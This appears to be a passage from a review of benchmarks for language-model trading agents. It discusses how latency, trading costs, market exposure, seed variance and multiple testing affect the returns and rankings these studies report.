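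A return of 26.5% in a day is about what an agent would get from twelve trades in a row that each earned 2% on the whole account. The result may therefore depend on a dozen or so events, all on 5 August 2024, when the S&P 500 fell 3% and Japan's main share index fell 12%. Even on such an unusual day, a 2% gap within a second is extraordinary for a stock as heavily traded as Nvidia. For a stock with 2% daily volatility, it would be about 150 times the typical one-second move. Some gaps of this size in trading records may come from late reports or odd trades that nobody else could have joined.

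According to the paper's appendix, other traders close these gaps within milliseconds. If so, agents that need 713 ms and 1,302 ms would both arrive too late to earn the profit HFTBench credits to them. Its linear penalty still leaves slow agents part of a profit that faster traders would already have taken.

The penalty also guarantees that a faster model earns more if its decisions stay the same, so the experiment can't show how much speed is worth in a real market. The penalty doesn't fully explain the results either. Between 1,302 and 801 ms, the larger model gained 1.2 percentage points for every 100 ms saved, but between 801 and 713 ms it gained 3.8. The extra compression made the fastest version slightly worse at predicting text, so better judgement is unlikely to explain the larger gain. It may have made a few luckier trades. Kang and colleagues also report only the best compression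 setting for each model, chosen on the same day's data, which favours lucky results.

The comparison between the two model sizes is more informative. The smaller model made bad enough decisions to lose money, even though the simulator gave it better prices for replying faster. The experiment covered only two stocks and one day, so it can't show how large a model has to be to trade well.

### Does longer reasoning pay for the time it takes?

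A slower reply could be worthwhile if the extra reasoning improved an agent's decisions enough. *Agents Are Not Algorithms* (Cheng, Granger and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market that keeps moving while the model reasons, varying both the amount of reasoning and the speed of the market. The agent receives offers to trade, called tenders, and has to choose which to accept before they expire. It then has to trade out of the resulting positions.

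More reasoning helped the agents choose better tenders, but it also led them to try to accept expired offers and left them with positions they had failed to close. The net effect depended on the speed of the market. The agents became competitive with a conventional trading algorithm when the model only judged the tenders, while ordinary code prepared the calculations and closed the positions. This suggests that an agent can take some time to reason if the steps that depend on speed don't have to wait for it.

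*The Price of Thought* reports a larger test of slower trading, using real stocks. Chen and Wang gave three models, DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same information about 100 US stocks on 241 days in 2024 and changed only how much each model reasoned. The models saw either numerical data, news with company names, or news with the names hidden. Chen and Wang used the same rules throughout to turn the models' scores into a portfolio.

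In the main comparison, Chen and Wang raised each model's reasoning from its lowest setting to "low". They tested three models with three kinds of information each, and none of the nine tests showed a reliable change in returns after trading costs. The largest difference was a gain of 6.2 bp a day for DeepSeek with numerical data, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −7.2 to +19.6 bp.

The tests could have missed a valuable improvement. Chen and Wang calculate that the smallest effect the tests had an 80% chance of detecting was between 6.2 and 19.2 basis points a day, depending on the test. Even 6.2 basis points a day is worth about 15% a year, so the tests would probably have missed a gain of 5% a year.

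The amount of reasoning at the "low" setting also varies widely between models. GPT-5.6 Luna's replies at that setting averaged only about 90 reasoning tokens for 25 stocks, or fewer than four per stock, so its three tests provide almost no evidence about long reasoning. Only DeepSeek ran at higher settings. On a sample of 48 days, its maximum setting did worse than no reasoning by 4 to 8 bp a day with all three kinds of information, though every confidence interval included zero.

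Chen and Wang ran each model three times on those 48 days to see whether the results would repeat. With company names hidden, low reasoning reduced DeepSeek's returns in all three runs, by an average of 9.0 bp a day (confidence interval −16.2 to −1.8). They describe this as evidence of harm, but over the full 241 days the same comparison showed a gain of 1.4 bp a day, with an interval that included zero. The repeated runs show that the loss on those days did not come from one unusual set of replies, but they add no new market days. GPT-5.6 Luna's results in the same test were less stable, with a gain of 5.8 bp a day in one run and losses of 6.7 and 2.4 bp in the others.

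Chen and Wang cite two other studies with similar findings. Sodha found that a reasoning model had no advantage after costs in ranking stocks, and Sitjar found no main improvement from step-by-step reasoning in an agent that traded an S&P 500 fund.

In Chen and Wang's simulator, the time a model spent reasoning did not affect the price at which its trades filled. The models saw news published before 9:00, and their trades filled at the 9:30 open however long they took. A four-minute reply would normally have fitted into that half hour. Reasoning showed no reliable benefit even under these favourable conditions. An agent that reasoned for four minutes during the trading day could also miss part of the expected price move, and would have to make up for that loss.

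## How results change when costs and delays are switched on

A trading agent that looks profitable with free, instant fills may lose its lead once the simulator charges for trades and delays orders. Running the same agent under both conditions would test this. Xue notes that evaluations of language-model agents rarely report whether the agents' rankings stay the same when costs and delays are added. Many studies also give too little detail about costs for readers to work this out themselves.

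### What published studies disclose

Xu and colleagues assessed 14 papers and found that none fully reported its costs. Seven reported nothing about costs, including the papers on FinMem, FinCon and TradingAgents. The other seven varied in what they disclosed. For example, MarketSenseAI deducts 5 basis points per trade, HedgeAgents reports the expense of running the system, and ATLAS states that it leaves out trading frictions. Xu and colleagues chose the papers to compare different designs, so these proportions don't apply to the whole field.

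The survey by Xia and colleagues covers more of the field, but its two versions give very different figures. The earlier version, which Qu and Chen cite, is an audit of 77 studies. Only one of the 19 that tested actual trades explicitly modeled transaction costs. The current version covers 185 studies, and Xia and colleagues count explicit transaction costs in 47 of 80. Most of those 80 come from a second search, for work published between March and September 2026. That search used a single preprint server, whereas the first used several databases, so the rise from 5% to 59% doesn't reliably show a trend.

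Newer benchmarks seem more likely to model trading costs. Qu and Chen count one of seven benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 as doing so, and four of five from 2026, not counting their own. But a study that charges 5 bp throughout gives only the return after costs, so readers can't tell how much the charge changed the agent's trades, or whether a different agent would have won at 10 bp.

### Changing one friction at a time

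To measure the effect of a friction, researchers rerun the test with only that friction changed, using the same agent, prices, starting cash and seeds (the settings that fix a run's random choices). If they raise fees and add a delay in the same run, they can't tell which of the two reduced the return. They also need some runs with several frictions together, because the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects.

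The agent also has to trade again under the new conditions, because different fills can change its later orders. The benchmark paper *AlphaOpsBench* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for changes to fees, capital and liquidity in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events.

When a language model is rerun with a friction switched on, its results can change both because of the friction and because its replies vary by chance. A rule-based agent always makes the same decision in the same situation, so it shows the mechanical effect of a friction clearly, but it can't show how a language model would respond to a depleted account.

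### TradeArena: one agent under six sets of conditions

The clearest single-friction results come from rule-based agents in TradeArena, a testbed that Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, built for studying trading decisions. The main agent buys assets with recent gains and favourable simulated news, up to a limit per asset. It made 120 decisions on three artificial assets, and the figures are averages over three seeds:

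| Conditions | Return | Fill rate | Slippage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal fills | 48.6% | 96.5% | 271 |
| Realistic fills | 42.3% | 87.6% | 4,306 |
| Low liquidity | 41.7% | 88.4% | 4,776 |
| High costs | 38.3% | 87.1% | 6,331 |
| Constrained latency | 33.0% | 72.2% | 6,621 |
| Severe latency | 27.6% | 61.1% | 5,438 |

Late and missing fills hurt this agent more than bad prices did. Slippage was almost the same under high costs and constrained latency, but under constrained latency far fewer orders filled and the return was 5.3 percentage points lower. Severe latency caused less slippage than high costs, yet the return was 10.7 points lower. The agent's momentum signal alone returned 42.6%, while the simulated news alone returned 5.3%, so nearly all its profit came from following trends. Delays probably hurt it more because a late order misses part of the trend.

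Xue repeated the main cases with 30 seeds and compared the agent with a buy-and-hold portfolio that had realistic fills. The agent led by 19.0 points with ideal fills and 13.7 with realistic fills. Severe latency cut the lead to 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 5.2). The prices came from a formula with trends the agent could find, so the size of its lead is not evidence of how well it would do with real stocks.

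Xue also ran the agent on real prices for the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ether from May 2021 to May 2026, with one decision a week. The agent returned 96.5% with ideal fills and 13.6% with realistic ones, slightly less than the 14.3% from buying and holding under the same conditions. Two of the three assets are cryptocurrencies, so these results are only partly evidence about equities.

### How much of the gap comes from rejected orders?

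The simulator rejected none of the agent's orders with ideal fills and 62 with realistic fills. A rejected purchase leaves the money in cash, which can lower returns in a rising market. But the simulator also rejected 68 orders from the buy-and-hold portfolio, which should hardly need to trade. Xue gives no result for buying and holding with ideal fills, so it isn't clear how much the realistic simulator cost a passive investor.

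Other results suggest that rejections are not the main cause. A version of the agent without position limits had 221 rejected orders over the five years and returned 7.5%, only about six percentage points less than the main agent, which had 62. When Xue split the period into four overlapping two-year windows, the version without limits had 331 rejections and an average return of 25.5%, while the main agent had 93 rejections and an average return of 9.0%. The two versions also held different portfolios, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of rejections.

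Slippage could account for much of the gap between a 96.5% gain and a 13.6% gain over five years. Costs would have to take about 10% of the account each year to produce that gap. An agent that replaced a fifth of its portfolio every week would lose that much at about 50 bp per dollar traded. That rate is far too high for the S&P 500, but the simulator may have charged it on cryptocurrencies. Xue's later experiment on rankings, which uses the same testbed, worsens each fill price by a tenth of the bar's high-low range. If the earlier test used the same rule, a Bitcoin order would have cost 50 bp on a day when the price stayed within a 5% range.

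Xue's four historical cases don't include a run with slippage on and rejections off, which would help separate the effects of the two. Xue uses the realistic fills in the weekly test as a check on large orders and thin markets, and does not claim that short delays drive weekly returns.

Xue varied liquidity and delay on individual stocks in only one test, which covered 51 US stocks and 40 hourly decisions. The rule-based agent lost 1.4% with realistic fills and 2.2% with low liquidity, but gained 2.0% with a longer delay. Over a single week, one lucky price move while an order waits can outweigh everything else, so this test is too short to show how delay affects returns on average.

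### Why frictions can change a ranking

An agent's return after costs is roughly its return before costs minus the value it trades times the cost per dollar. Suppose a busy agent earns 12% before costs and trades 40 times the value of its account in a year, while a patient agent earns 10% and trades 10 times. At 5 bp per dollar, the busy agent finishes ahead, with 10% to the patient agent's 9.5%. At 10 bp it finishes behind, with 8% to 9%. They change places at

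*c* = (12% − 10%) / (40 − 10) = 6.7 bp

Trading costs can change the ranking of two agents only if the agents trade different amounts or pay different costs per dollar traded. Xu and colleagues raise the problem that costs could change the ranking in ATLAS, which compares its agents without frictions.

In an experiment on rankings, Xue tested the idea with language models. Five models and seven simple rules, such as buy and hold, traded the same artificial price paths under six sets of conditions. In the near-ideal setting, every order filled at once for a charge of 3 bp. The default setting added a delay of one price bar, a limit on order size, and charges for market impact and volatile bars. Xue used Kendall's tau to measure how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical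 ones.

In calm markets, tau between the near-ideal and default rankings was 0.82, with 6 of the 66 pairs of agents changing order. In volatile markets it was 0.21, with 26 pairs changing order. With near-ideal fills, the top five agents in volatile markets were all simple rules, but under the default setting four of the top five were language models. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from ninth to second. Either ranking alone could easily mislead a reader about whether language models trade better than simple rules.

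Neither ranking is reliable, because the leading agents' scores were close and their confidence intervals overlapped. The test had only two assets and 12 decisions. With ten assets and almost the same set of agents, tau in volatile markets was 0.85. Rankings by total return were also more stable than rankings by Sharpe ratio, with a tau of 0.70 in the volatile two-asset test. A single late fill can change the volatility of 12 returns a lot while barely changing the final balance.

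Differences in turnover explain much of the change in rankings. Xue sorted the agents into three groups of four by how much they traded. In volatile markets, only 3 of the 18 pairs within a group changed places, compared with 23 of the 48 pairs from different groups. The groups are small, and Xue based them on trading under the default setting, where frictions had already affected how much the agents traded.

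Harsher conditions did not always change the ranking more. With a three-bar delay, fewer than half of the orders filled in volatile markets, but tau was 0.58, so the ranking changed less than under the default setting, where about 83% filled. A friction that hurts every agent equally doesn't change their ranking. For the same reason, a researcher can't correct a ranking by adjusting each agent's score separately. An agent's own fill rate and slippage explained less than 2% of its change in rank, so Xue recommends rerunning every agent.

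The experiment also shows why re-pricing old trades isn't enough. For nine of the agents in volatile markets, Xue applied the default frictions to the decisions they had made with near-ideal fills, and tau was 0.56. When the agents made new decisions under those frictions, tau was 0.44. The frictions therefore changed the ranking even when the decisions were fixed. The further drop may come from agents reacting to different balances, or simply from the models giving new replies.

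The effect was smaller on real prices. Xue ran the seven simple rules on eight exchange-traded funds and Bitcoin, and tau ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Xue left the language models out of this test because they might have memorized data from those years.

### TradingAgents before and after costs

There is less evidence from complete language-model systems. One of the best known is TradingAgents, in which language models play the different roles of a trading firm. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of it on five stocks over one year, from *The Alpha Illusion* by Ye and colleagues. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

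A fall of that size is plausible. If the portfolio's volatility was 20% a year, a drop of 0.21 in the ratio means costs took about 4.2% of its value a year. To lose that much at 5 bp per dollar traded, the system would have had to replace its whole portfolio about every six trading days, which an agent that decides daily could easily do.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless warn that the published results lack the detail needed to reconstruct the portfolio's Sharpe ratio or reconcile all the parts of the cost. A reader therefore can't tell whether the system traded too much or the researchers set the trading costs too high. The result shows that costs can halve a modest Sharpe ratio, but it can't be used to estimate their effect on TradingAgents in general, let alone on other systems.

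### CLQT's cost settings

CLQT, Qu and Chen's benchmark, offers four cost settings, from zero to high. Qu and Chen report results for three of them, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite managing $1 million in large US stocks over 26 fortnightly rounds:

| Cost setting | Sharpe ratio | Volatility | Maximum drawdown | Trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.26 | 11.0% | 4.1% | $3,353 |
| Medium | 2.07 | 13.3% | 6.0% | $4,787 |
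| High | −1.06 | 70.9% | 75.9% | $411,154 |

The Sharpe ratio was 0.19 lower with medium costs than with low costs. The extra charge was $1,434, or 0.14% of the starting account, which with volatility of 11% can account for only about 0.01 of the difference. The rest must come from different trading decisions. Qu and Chen attribute it to noise, since they ran the medium setting only once and the ratio typically varied by 0.42 in either direction between repeated runs of the same configuration.

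The high setting clearly changed the result, but it isn't realistic. It took about 5.3% of the portfolio each round, although the agent traded only about 28% of it. That is almost 19% of the value traded, compared with about 4 basis points at the low setting. Qu and Chen themselves call the setting miscalibrated. The recorded costs are also well below the loss of about $750,000, so either part of the charge entered through the fill prices or something else went wrong.

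The experiment therefore has no informative setting between a negligible cost and an absurdly high one. Settings of 10, 20 and 50 bp per dollar traded would have been more useful. At this agent's rate of trading, they would cost about 0.8%, 1.6% and 3.9% of the account over the year. Qu and Chen would still have needed several runs at each setting to distinguish the effect on the Sharpe ratio from noise.

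Switching off cost modelling made the agent spend more on trading and raised the ratio by 0.37 on average, but that increase is within the range of normal variation.

### Reading OpenPM's cost curve

In OpenPM, Cai and colleagues had five models each manage $1 million in S&P 500 stocks, with one decision on each of 44 trading days. Each model built its portfolio from ratings that the same analyst model supplied. The returns before and after costs are published, and the formula for the benchmark's cost curve, which re-prices the same trades, gives the returns at double costs:

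| Model | No costs | Actual costs | Double costs | Turnover | Cost per dollar traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.8% | 13.7% | 12.6% | 22.9 | 4.8 bp |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 25.8 | 3.9 bp |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.4% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 43.6 | 6.0 bp |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 41.4 | 4.1 bp |
| GPT-5 | 5.5% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 21.6 | 6.0 bp |

Turnover here is the total value of purchases and sales divided by the average account value. Before costs, Qwen3-Max ranks third, ahead of the S&P 500 fund, which gained 5.8%. After costs, it falls behind both the fund and GPT-4o-mini, and when costs are doubled, it ranks last.

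Cai and colleagues conclude that turnover drives costs, and the two models that traded the most paid the most. But Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 paid about 50% more per dollar traded than DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, presumably because they chose stocks with wider spreads. GPT-5 paid more in total than DeepSeek-V3.2 even though it traded less.

An agent's earnings per dollar traded matter more than how often it trades. Before costs, Claude Opus 4.7 beat the fund by 9.0 percentage points and traded 22.9 times its account, so it could have paid about 39 bp per dollar traded before losing its lead. DeepSeek-V3.2 could have paid 19 bp, but Qwen3-Max could have paid only 3.7 bp and GPT-4o-mini only 2.4 bp, less than either actually paid. GPT-5 did not beat the fund even before costs. Frictions therefore hurt strategies most when they make many trades with a small expected gain on each. Delay hurts most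 when that gain is also short-lived, as with TradeArena's trend follower.

The most useful point on a cost curve is where the agent's return equals that of the passive alternative. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max reach it at about 0.6 times the simulator's trading costs, DeepSeek-V3.2 at almost five times, and Claude Opus 4.7 at about eight times. A lead that disappears at 1.2 times the assumed cost deserves little trust, because few simulators estimate costs that accurately.

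OpenPM's curve is always a straight line because the trades are fixed. It covers only the spread and leaves out market impact. Cai and colleagues took the spread from a single exchange, which probably overstates it for these stocks. For a much larger account, market impact would raise the cost of each dollar traded, and the same multiples would no longer describe the likely range.

Each agent ran only once, so small gaps between two agents' curves mean little. GPT-4o-mini finished 0.3 points ahead of Qwen3-Max after costs. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. Wang's test periods are different, but a second run could easily have reversed the order of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max at the same costs.

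## Separating skill from market exposure and luck

An agent's return doesn't show whether it can pick stocks, even after all costs are deducted, and Xu and colleagues found no paper that fully reported its costs. Most agents can only buy stocks, not short them, so they tend to make money when the market rises, whichever stocks they pick. The return also depends on luck, both in how the market moved during the test and in what the model happened to reply.

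### What the market would have paid anyway

Suppose an agent keeps half its money in cash and gains 9% in a year when cash earns 4% and an index fund gains 14%. It trailed the fund, but it earned exactly what it would have earned by putting the other half of its money in the fund. Its exposure to the market, usually called beta, was 0.5, and that explains the whole return.

A factor regression makes this comparison for several sources of return at once. Wang fits each run's daily returns to

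return above cash = α + *b*₁ × market + *b*₂ × size + *b*₃ × growth + *b*₄ × momentum + error

with these four factors:

| Factor | Daily return |
|---|---|
| Market | S&P 500 fund minus cash |
| Size | Small companies minus the S&P 500 fund |
| Growth | Nasdaq 100 minus the S&P 500 fund |
| Momentum | Best third of the benchmark's stocks minus the worst third, ranked by their return from six months to one month earlier |

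Each *b* is an exposure. If *b*₁ is 0.6, the agent typically gains 0.6% on a day when the market beats cash by 1% and the other factors are flat. The intercept α, or alpha, is the average daily return when all four factors return zero. Multiplying it by 252 gives a yearly figure.

Suppose the market beats cash by 10% in a year, growth stocks beat the fund by 5%, and the other two factors return nothing. An agent with a market exposure of 0.6 and a growth exposure of 0.4 would earn about 6% + 2% = 8% above cash without any skill at picking stocks. If it earned 9% above cash, its alpha would be 1%.

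An alpha of 1% can't be interpreted without its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. In Wang's runs, which each cover about a year, the median standard error was 7.2% a year, so an alpha would have to reach about 14% a year to be statistically significant. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the length of the test. An alpha of 3% a year, which would be excellent for a professional fund, would therefore take about 23 years of testing to become significant.

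The regression also assumes exposures stay the same throughout the test. If an agent sells before a crash and buys back before the rebound, some of the gain shows up as alpha even though it picked no good stocks. Bad timing lowers alpha in the same way.

### Returns and alphas in rta-bench-1

Wang ran the regression on 91 runs of six models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant. The average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. Chance errors partly cancel in the average, so it is stronger evidence than any single run, and it suggests that the agents as a group had at most a very small positive alpha.

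In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return, counting the size of each part and ignoring its sign. For example, if market exposure added 6 points, growth exposure subtracted 1 and alpha subtracted 2, the sizes would total 9 points, and the two exposures would make up 7 of them, or 78%.

The table gives average returns and yearly alphas for four of the models, in runs that hid company names and dates:

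| | 2026 return | 2026 alpha | 2022 return | 2022 alpha | 2020 return | 2020 alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +1.8% | +0.4% | −0.5% | +25.4% | +3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | +3.5% | −3.7% | −3.0% | +0.9% | −8.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −1.6% | −8.4% | −8.9% | +13.7% | −9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −8.7% | −1.6% | +2.7% | +10.6% | +7.7% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | | −18.6% | | +17.2% | |

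In 2022, the six models had only 44% of their money in stocks, so they would have lost less than the fund with almost any selection of stocks. Each did lose less on average, so a leaderboard for that year would make all six look skilled. In 2020, Sonnet 4.6 beat the fund by favouring growth stocks, and its alpha was only about half its standard error.

The highest alpha in any run was +23.8% a year, from a Llama run over 2020 that made just five decisions. It was not statistically significant either, because the return of a portfolio built from so few decisions depends on a few stocks.

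The agents' timing in the 2020 crash was poor. On average, stocks made up 69% of their accounts when the market peaked on 19 February, but only 14% when it hit bottom on 23 March. By the end of June, when prices had largely recovered, the share was still only 42%. This timing probably explains part of that year's negative alphas, so they don't prove that the agents picked bad stocks.

A simple trend-following rule earned 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than any agent. It was the best of five rules, though, and the other four did worse than the fund in 2026. Someone choosing a rule in January would not have known which would do best.

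### Comparing each trade with a random one

A run produces only one return but may contain hundreds of decisions. Wang scored 9,101 purchases and sales by comparing the stock with the S&P 500 fund over the next five trading days. A purchase earned credit if the stock beat the fund, and a sale if the stock fell behind it. The average score was −0.10%, with a confidence interval from −0.30% to +0.09%. The stocks that agents sold then beat the fund by 0.32%, so the agents tended to sell too early.

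The fund is a poor benchmark for a list of today's largest companies, so Wang also compared the agents with random choices. The software made 1,000 random versions of each run by replacing the stock in every decision with another stock picked at random from the same sector, keeping the day and direction the same. It then recalculated the average score for each version. A run that beats 700 of its 1,000 random versions is at the 70th percentile, and runs without skill should average the 50th.

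The 91 runs averaged the 54th percentile. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about three points, and an average of 54 would be well within the range expected by chance. The true uncertainty is larger because many runs used the same model on the same days. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected at each end by chance.

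Wang repeated the test on whole portfolios, keeping the daily weights but swapping the holdings. The agents averaged the 48th percentile against portfolios with replacements from the same sector and the 55th against those with replacements from any sector, so their choice of sectors may have helped slightly. The same-sector test is narrow because 56 stocks in 11 sectors leave only about four alternatives for each pick.

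*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses a similar test for sales alone. For each sale, it draws a random stock on the same date and checks whether that stock fell afterwards. The share of the agent's sold stocks that fell must exceed the share in most of 5,000 random sets. The test separates good selling from the effect of a market in which most stocks were falling anyway.

Wang also examined what the agents traded on, because the random-choice results don't explain why their picks failed. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with good news, as measured by the benchmark's news score, but the news brought them no measurable benefit. The rank correlation between that score and how much a stock outperformed the fund over the next five days was only 0.004. When two of the models traded without any headlines, their returns changed by an average of −0.3 percentage points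 (interval −3.4 to +2.7). Giving them another company's headlines changed returns by −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1).

### Agents follow rules better than they pick stocks

In another experiment, Wang prompted GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. Its average share in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, with a drop in all six pairs of runs, and its maximum drawdown fell by 9.4 points. A flat rule to keep 50% in cash lowered the share in stocks by 49.6 points. These results come from one model trading nine stocks and index funds. They are averages over a run, so they don't show that the model followed its instructions at every decision.

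None of the rules measurably improved returns or helped the agent pick better stocks. They changed how much the agent invested, which helped in the falling market of 2022 and hurt in the rebound of 2020. The 50% cash rule added 24.3 points in 2022 and subtracted 24.8 points in 2020.

A prompt that changes an agent's market exposure can easily appear to improve its skill. In a pilot study with three models, four risk rules together raised the return in eight of nine pairs, by an average of 7.3 points. Most of the gain came from how much stock the agents held and when, and only about a ninth came from which stocks they held. The gain did not recur when Wang then tested the same four rules on GPT-5.6 Luna with two seeds per period. The return fell by 7.5 points, with an interval from −23.1 to +6.2.

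### KTD-FIN's attribution on Chinese stocks

Zhu and colleagues calculate exposures from the stocks an agent holds each day instead of estimating them from a year of its returns. For every trading day, they fit this equation across the stocks of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies:

stock's return = common return + sum of (exposure to each style × that style's return) + stock-specific return

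The nine styles include momentum, volatility and liquidity. Each day's exposures use only data from before that day. Weighting the parts of each stock's return by the agent's holdings splits the agent's return into a common part, a style part and a selection part. Suppose a stock makes up 10% of the account and rises 3% on a day when the common return and the stock's styles account for 2%. The remaining 1% adds 0.1 points to the agent's selection score. Because the exposures change daily, market timing affects the common and style parts but not the selection score.

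Ten models traded from January 2024 to 10 April 2026 with names and dates hidden, while the CSI 300 gained 36.9%. Five of them were:

| Model | Headline return | Common | Style | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
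| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

Qwen3.6-Plus beat the index by 48 percentage points, but its selection score was slightly negative (−0.7). Most of its lead came from style, and the language models as a group tended to hold volatile stocks that had recently moved. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the ten with a positive selection score (+0.2). The attribution has no margins of error, so these two scores should be treated as equal.

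The three parts don't add up to the headline return. For Qwen3.6-Plus they total 70.3%, probably because the attribution adds daily returns without compounding them. For GPT-5.5 they total only 36.9%, which is too far below the headline return for compounding alone to explain. The headline figures are medians over several runs and the attribution figures are averages, so one poor run could account for the rest of the gap.

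The very negative selection scores may also include trading costs. The four models with the worst scores also traded the most, with yearly turnover of 73 to 101 times the account. At KTD-FIN's charges, that much trading would cost between 7% and 20% of the account a year, depending on whether turnover counts one side of each trade or both. The formula for selection has no cost term, but the attributed totals are generally close to those implied by the returns after costs. The scores may therefore understate how well some of these agents picked stocks.

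KTD-FIN's agents saw only market data, so the test can't show whether a model could pick stocks by reading company accounts. The evidence therefore doesn't quite support the conclusion in the title of *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026), an investor's commentary on the study.

### Running the same agent twice

In rta-bench-1, two runs of the same model in the same period that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the 2026 period, the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart. The 5.2-point figure covers all three periods and the 8.7-point figure covers only one, but they are close enough that a single run can't rank most of these models.

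GPT-5.6 Luna traded the 2026 period six times with names hidden. Five runs returned between 1.5% and 8.6%. The sixth returned 16.1%, four percentage points more than the S&P 500 fund, with about a third of the fund's market exposure. On its own, the sixth run would make the model look like an excellent trader.

In rta-bench-1, the seed fixes only the aliases that replace company names in masked runs. Repeating a run with the same seed still changed the return by 5.4 points on average, partly because the benchmark's code had changed slightly between runs. The rest presumably comes from the model giving different replies to the same prompt.

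If returns follow a normal distribution, an average gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Comparing two models on *n* runs each then leaves a standard error of

4.6 × √(2/*n*)

which is 6.5 points for one run each and 3.8 points for three. Showing that one model really earns 3 points more than another on those days would take about 19 runs of each.

Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaForgeBench*, measured how often a model repeats its decisions, using Bitcoin instead of shares and charging no trading costs. Six models decided once a day through 2025 whether to buy, hold or sell, and every purchase put the whole account into Bitcoin. Each model traded the year five times at a temperature of zero, the setting that should make its replies as repeatable as possible. Four of the results were:

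| Model | Days on which two runs agreed | Range of returns over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | about −20% to +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | about −30% to +10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | about −40% to −10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% to 48% | almost −50% to about zero |

The agreement rates are less impressive than they look because GPT-5.2 chose "hold" more than 80% of the time. Two unrelated runs that each held on 80% of days and split the rest evenly between buying and selling would agree on 66% of days.

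Small rounding differences in a model's calculations can change its reply even at a temperature of zero. One different reply may then leave the agent holding Bitcoin in one run and cash in another for weeks. A portfolio of ten stocks should vary less between runs, because a single order changes only part of it.

Zhang and colleagues propose having the model write the code for a trading strategy once and letting ordinary software run it, so that the same data always leads to the same decision. In their benchmark, average scores hardly changed between temperature settings, though averaging over hundreds of strategies would make almost any score look stable. The approach also tests a different ability, since the model no longer reacts to events as they happen.

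Repeated runs reduce only the luck that comes from random variation in the model's replies. Every run trades the same days, so a model that tends to buy chip makers will do well every time if chip makers rise over that period. Repeated runs also don't correct for the model's memory of the period, a stock list chosen with hindsight or an error in the simulator. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that the same strategy can get a materially different Sharpe ratio in another backtesting program, even if it has passed every statistical correction for luck.

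### How uncertain a Sharpe ratio is

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived how far a measured Sharpe ratio is likely to be from the true one. For a yearly ratio *SR* calculated from *y* years of independent daily returns, the standard error is about

√((1 + *SR*²/504) / *y*)

For ordinary values, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over *y* years is almost exactly 1/√*y*, or 1.0 after one year and 0.32 after ten. Fifty trading days are about a fifth of a year, which gives a standard error of 2.2. Over that period, an agent with a true ratio of 1, a very good result for a fund, could easily show anything from −3.4 to +5.4.

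Collecting prices every minute instead of every day would barely reduce the error, because it depends on how many years the test covers. Wang's data fit the formula well. Among 26 leaderboard entries of about a year each, the 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio had a median width of 3.9, or about two standard errors on each side of the estimate.

### The best of many agents

A leaderboard draws attention to its winner, which is likely to have been lucky. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how high the best Sharpe ratio should be among *N* independent strategies whose true ratios are all zero:

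expected best ≈ (1/√*y*) × [(1 − γ) × *Z*(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × *Z*(1 − 1/(*Ne*))]

Here γ is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and *Z*(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. For 21 agents over 50 days, the approximation gives 4.3. The exact answer is about 4.2, as in this table of exact values:

| Agents without skill | Best after 50 days | Best after one year | Best after five years |
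|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 21 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Someone who tests 21 agents with no skill for 50 days should expect the best one to have a higher annualized Sharpe ratio than almost any fund in history. Trying many prompts on one agent has the same effect. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, testing more than about 45 independent versions makes it likely that the best will show a ratio of 1 even if none has any skill.

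Language-model agents are not independent, since they trade the same stocks and often choose the same ones. *Unanimously Bullish* reports a shared bias even among trading signals produced separately. If the ratios of every pair of agents had a correlation of 0.5, the expected highest ratio among 21 agents would fall from 4.2 to about 3.0. But in a rising market the whole group also shares a gain unrelated to skill, so it is better to apply the calculation to returns after removing factor exposure.

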